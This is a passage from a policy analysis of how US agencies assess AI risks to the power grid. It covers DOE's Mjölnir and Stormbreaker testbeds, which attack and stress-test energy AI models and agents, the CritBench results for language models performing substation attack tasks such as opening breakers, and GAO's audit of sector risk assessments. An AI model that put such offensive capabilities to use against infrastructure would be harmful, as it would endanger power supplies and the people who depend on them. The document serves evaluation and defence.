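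A utility can learn little about the risk of blackouts from the 2026 statement, even if it is right, because "critical infrastructure" includes hospitals and banks as well as power companies, and exploiting a vulnerability may mean getting into an office computer. DOE has not publicly said that anyone has used AI to reach the controls of an American power system.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

CESER and Livermore have built two testbeds that could supply better evidence. They launched one of them, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, in April 2026 for utilities and technology companies to test how well energy AI models withstand attacks. Users upload a model and run attacks against it. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how it performs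 when something fails or an attacker has compromised it. A utility choosing between two forecasting models could see which is harder to manipulate and by how much.

Mjölnir measures how weak the defender's AI is. A poor score would be a good reason not to let a model influence which generators run, but it would not show whether language models help people break into substations.

Stormbreaker, which followed in July 2026, can address that question. It extends Mjölnir to language models and to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. CESER argues for it in the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) on the grounds that an ordinary benchmark gives different models the same fixed set of problems and so varies only the model. In practice, the result also depends on the model's instructions,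 guidance and tools, and on the system it is working on.

Stormbreaker offers two ways of testing. In **configuration transfer**, the user changes one or more of these components and measures the effect in a controlled experiment. For instance, the same model could attempt a task twice on a simulated substation, first with general-purpose software and then with tools made for substation equipment. If everything else stays fixed, any difference in success comes from the tools.

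In **limit discovery**, the user makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The user might start with a small network and full documentation, then add devices and remove documents. This is useful when models improve quickly, because a scenario that can be made harder will still show a difference between this year's model and next year's after every model passes a fixed test.

CESER wants infrastructure operators to use Stormbreaker to find out how well AI supports defence and how well it works "in offensive or adversarial contexts". Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had similarly called on DOE for facilities to test whether a model could threaten energy security. The tests can show whether a model can carry out a given step in an attack. To measure how much AI adds, testers would also need people to attempt the same scenarios without it, and CESER's announcement describes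 no such comparison.

No results from either testbed appear to be public. Utilities and vendors that test their own systems have little reason to publish the weaknesses they find, and a detailed account of what a model can do to a substation would also help attackers. CESER could still release less sensitive results, such as how much the models' capabilities changed from one generation to the next.

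*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), a published academic study, tested five language models on 81 tasks based on digital substations: 30 on configuration files, 30 on recorded network traffic and 21 on a live, emulated device, where a task might be to open a circuit breaker. The best model, GPT-5.1, succeeded in 86.4 per cent of attempts overall and the weakest, GPT-5 nano, in 43.3 per cent. On the live tasks, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 60.1 per cent of attempts with general-purpose tools and 98.1 per cent with tools the researchers had built for substation protocols. Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, rose from 25.5 to 82.4 per cent, so with the specialised tools it did better than GPT-5.1 with general-purpose ones. This suggests that testing a model without specialised tools can badly underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do with it. However, the models began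 the live tasks already connected to the device, so they did not have to break into a utility or cross from IT to OT, and the emulated device lacked the manufacturers' own software that real protective relays run. The scores are also becoming outdated, because CritBench did not include Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5. By August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of general hacking exercises, was testing both as among the strongest models available.

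## The 2024 audit that found no measured level of risk

The full sector assessments are not public, so the best evidence of their contents is the audit that GAO published on 18 December 2024. GAO is independent of the agencies it audited. It began the audit on its own initiative in February 2024, within weeks of the deadline for the assessments.

### How the auditors scored the assessments

The auditors listed six activities that any AI risk assessment should include, based mainly on guidance from NIST and DHS. They checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO, including some at DHS. Then they read all 17 assessments and rated each activity as fully addressed if the assessment covered every element of it, partly addressed if it covered some but not all, and not addressed if it covered none.

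The last column of the table is an inference, explained below. The other figures are GAO's.

| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Energy (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 | Fully |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 | Fully |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 | Partly |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 | Not at all |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | 0 | 1 | Fully |
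| Match mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 | Partly |

An assessment had to cover threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact to identify risks fully. Most covered all of these except likelihood, which only one included. That one was still scored "partly", so it must have left out one of the other three factors. None of the 17 assessments measured the level of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the harm it would do.

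The assessments also matched mitigations to risks inconsistently. One mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable but did not name them. Another listed mitigations for attacks using AI but did not link them to particular risks. So at least one agency had considered how to defend against attackers who use AI, though GAO does not name it.

GAO scored the assessments for completeness, so a badly wrong probability would have got the same credit for likelihood as a good estimate. GAO also did not score attacks using AI separately from failures of a sector's own AI. The audit is strong evidence that the agencies had not measured the risk, but it provides no evidence on whether the risk is large or small.

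### What the scores reveal about energy

GAO did not link its findings to named sectors because the assessments might contain sensitive information. But it published how many activities each sector addressed fully, partly and not at all. The energy sector addressed three fully, two partly and one not at all, and only one combination of findings fits those counts.

No sector fully identified its risks, evaluated their level or matched mitigations to them, so energy's three full scores must be for documenting the method, identifying uses of AI and identifying mitigations. Its single "not at all" is for evaluating the level of risk, which no sector addressed. Its two partial scores must be for identifying risks and matching mitigations to them.

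Energy tied with five other sectors, including nuclear power and communications, for the best result. DOE's assessment was also one of only seven that linked any mitigations to risks.

The counts do not show whether DOE's assessment was the one that gave likelihoods. CESER's public summary gives none, but the full assessment might. Even if DOE estimated likelihood, it did not produce a level of risk.

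### What a probability would add

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cyberattack could cause a blackout costing $10 billion. The expected loss would be $10 million a year if the yearly probability of such a blackout were 0.1 per cent, and $500 million a year if it were 5 per cent.

If AI doubles the probability, the expected loss rises by $10 million a year in the first case and $500 million in the second. The attackers could be using the same phishing emails and malware in both, so a list of attack methods doesn't show which case applies. Knowing that AI doubles the probability isn't enough either without knowing the starting probability.

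The difference can decide whether a defence is worth paying for. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and halves the probability of the blackout. If attackers have AI, it would save $10 million a year in the first case, which is less than it costs, and $500 million a year in the second, which is ten times its cost.

GAO thinks agencies did not fully match mitigations to risks partly because the risk levels were missing. This explanation is only partly convincing. An agency can say that checking training data protects against tampering without knowing how likely tampering is, though it needs that probability to decide whether the checks should come before, say, better controls on remote access.

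### Why the agencies left likelihood out

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. CISA had acknowledged the problem at the time, when it thanked industry for its help "in light of the quick timelines" (Mitchell, 2024, *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments*). The agencies also had to consult outside government. Of the 18 industry councils that GAO surveyed, 17 confirmed that their lead agency had asked for their views. The deadline is a fair excuse for rough estimates, but ranking likelihoods roughly does not take long, and one agency included likelihood in the same 90 days.

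DHS's template explains more of the scores. It had sections for the method, the uses of AI and its risks, and the mitigations, but it omitted likelihood, the level of risk, and how mitigations matched risks. The assessments' weak areas correspond almost exactly to these omissions. Most agencies told GAO that they had followed the template, and CISA, which wrote it, was also the lead agency for nine of the 17 assessments. Agencies could still have looked beyond the template to NIST's 2012 general guide to risk assessment, which GAO drew on for its definitions.

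The third reason, according to CISA officials, was that the technology was still emerging and there was, and might continue to be, little historical data to inform the assessments. They had concentrated on identifying uses of AI in each sector and their risks. The lack of data is a better reason for not measuring the risk of a utility's new forecasting tool, which has no track record, than the risk from attackers, who were breaking into networks long before they had language models. But it is a real difficulty for the grid, because very few cyberattacks are known to have caused a blackout.

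### Estimating a rare event

With so few precedents, nobody can get a reliable probability by counting past blackouts. An assessor can instead split the attack into steps and estimate each one, given that the attackers have completed the steps before it:

$$p = p_{\text{try}} \times p_{\text{enter}} \times p_{\text{cross}} \times p_{\text{cut}}$$

Here $p_{\text{try}}$ is the chance that a capable group makes a serious attempt in a given year, $p_{\text{enter}}$ that it gets into the office network, $p_{\text{cross}}$ that it then reaches the control system, and $p_{\text{cut}}$ that it then cuts the power. With invented values of 20, 50, 10 and 30 per cent, the yearly probability of an attack that cuts the power is 0.3 per cent.

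If AI-written phishing raises the chance of entry from 50 to 60 per cent, the total rises only from 0.3 to 0.36 per cent. If AI doubles the chance of crossing into the control system, the total doubles to 0.6 per cent. An assessor who worked this way would at least know which evidence to look for. Authorised break-in tests at utilities could help estimate the middle steps, and experiments on simulated substations could help with the last.

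Some of this evidence may soon exist, though not in public. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. Such tests could help with the steps that depend on skill. They cannot measure $p_{\text{try}}$, which for the most capable attackers depends largely on a foreign government's decisions, so an assessor has to rely on the judgement of intelligence analysts to estimate it.

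The result would be very uncertain. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 4.8 per cent. That range includes the first of the $10 billion cases above and almost reaches the second. But even the lowest total would justify some cheap defences. An assessor may also be able to estimate how much AI changes one step without knowing the total.

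So the shortage of precedents justifies giving likelihood as a range or a ranking, but not leaving it out. The Trump administration also seems to believe that such risks can be quantified. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called for a National Risk Register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. The register was meant to inform intelligence work, federal budgets, and state and private investment. The order's 240-day deadline passed in November 2025, and in June 2026 the White House still described the register as something to be implemented.

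Secrecy need not prevent all publication. The British government updated its public risk register in July 2026 with warnings about the potential impact of catastrophic cyberattacks, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

### The revised guidance

CISA started to improve its guidance before the audit came out. It briefed the lead agencies in May 2024 on plans for the second round, held two workshops in July and issued a new template in August. In the template, CISA asked for specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and for mitigations matched to particular uses of AI. It also covered ways to quantify risks, such as percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template closed most of the gaps but did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk.

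On 14 November 2024, DHS and its AI advisory board published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The board had found that everyone involved in supplying and using AI needed clear guidance, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a notice from HSDL, an online library of security documents. The framework assigns roles to cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and the public sector, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). CISA officials told GAO that the framework covers impact but not likelihood. That is unsurprising in a document about responsibilities, but the lead agencies still had no method for estimating how probable an attack was.

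GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps in its guidance and template and share the changes with every lead agency. Sharing them mattered for energy because CISA was planning a workshop for the sectors it leads and had not said whether DOE and the other lead agencies would get the improvements.

DHS agreed in a letter of 2 December 2024 and promised all the lead agencies further guidance, with "consequence and likelihood scoring", by 31 March 2025. But the second round of assessments was due two months earlier, at the end of January. DHS wrote that it had already gone over the new approach at a workshop and would keep discussing it with the agencies before they submitted, so they might have been able to use some of it in that round.

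### The second round

President Trump revoked the order days before the second round of assessments was due, and there is no public record that any agency submitted one. Some may have had drafts, since CISA had been preparing agencies for the round since May, and an agency could have finished its assessment and kept it internal.

The promised guidance has not appeared either. GAO still lists its recommendation as open, and as of July 2026 DHS expected to carry it out by 31 March 2027, two years after the original date. DHS says no agency can develop a sector-specific risk assessment until the White House finishes reviewing the NSM-22 memorandum. CISA will discuss the subject with the lead agencies again once it has instructions.

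The White House order that began the review gave the national security adviser 180 days, ending in September 2025, to recommend changes to infrastructure policies, including NSM-22. The order does not suspend the memorandum or change the powers that Congress has given to agencies, and the 2021 statute on sector risks still applies. The pause therefore looks like a choice about how to manage the review, and DOE may have more freedom to assess AI risks to the grid than DHS's explanation suggests.

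Assessors will also need companies to be frank about their weaknesses. In July 2026, DHS proposed a replacement for the legal framework that had protected such discussions until 2025 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

DHS usually carries out GAO's recommendations eventually. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the department had implemented 86 per cent of the recommendations made five years earlier, compared with 77 per cent across the government. But DHS had 507 open recommendations in July 2026, and the AI guidance is not among the matters GAO highlights for the secretary's attention. GAO does highlight CISA's failure to give the lead agencies related guidance on working with other agencies to reduce cyber risks to OT.
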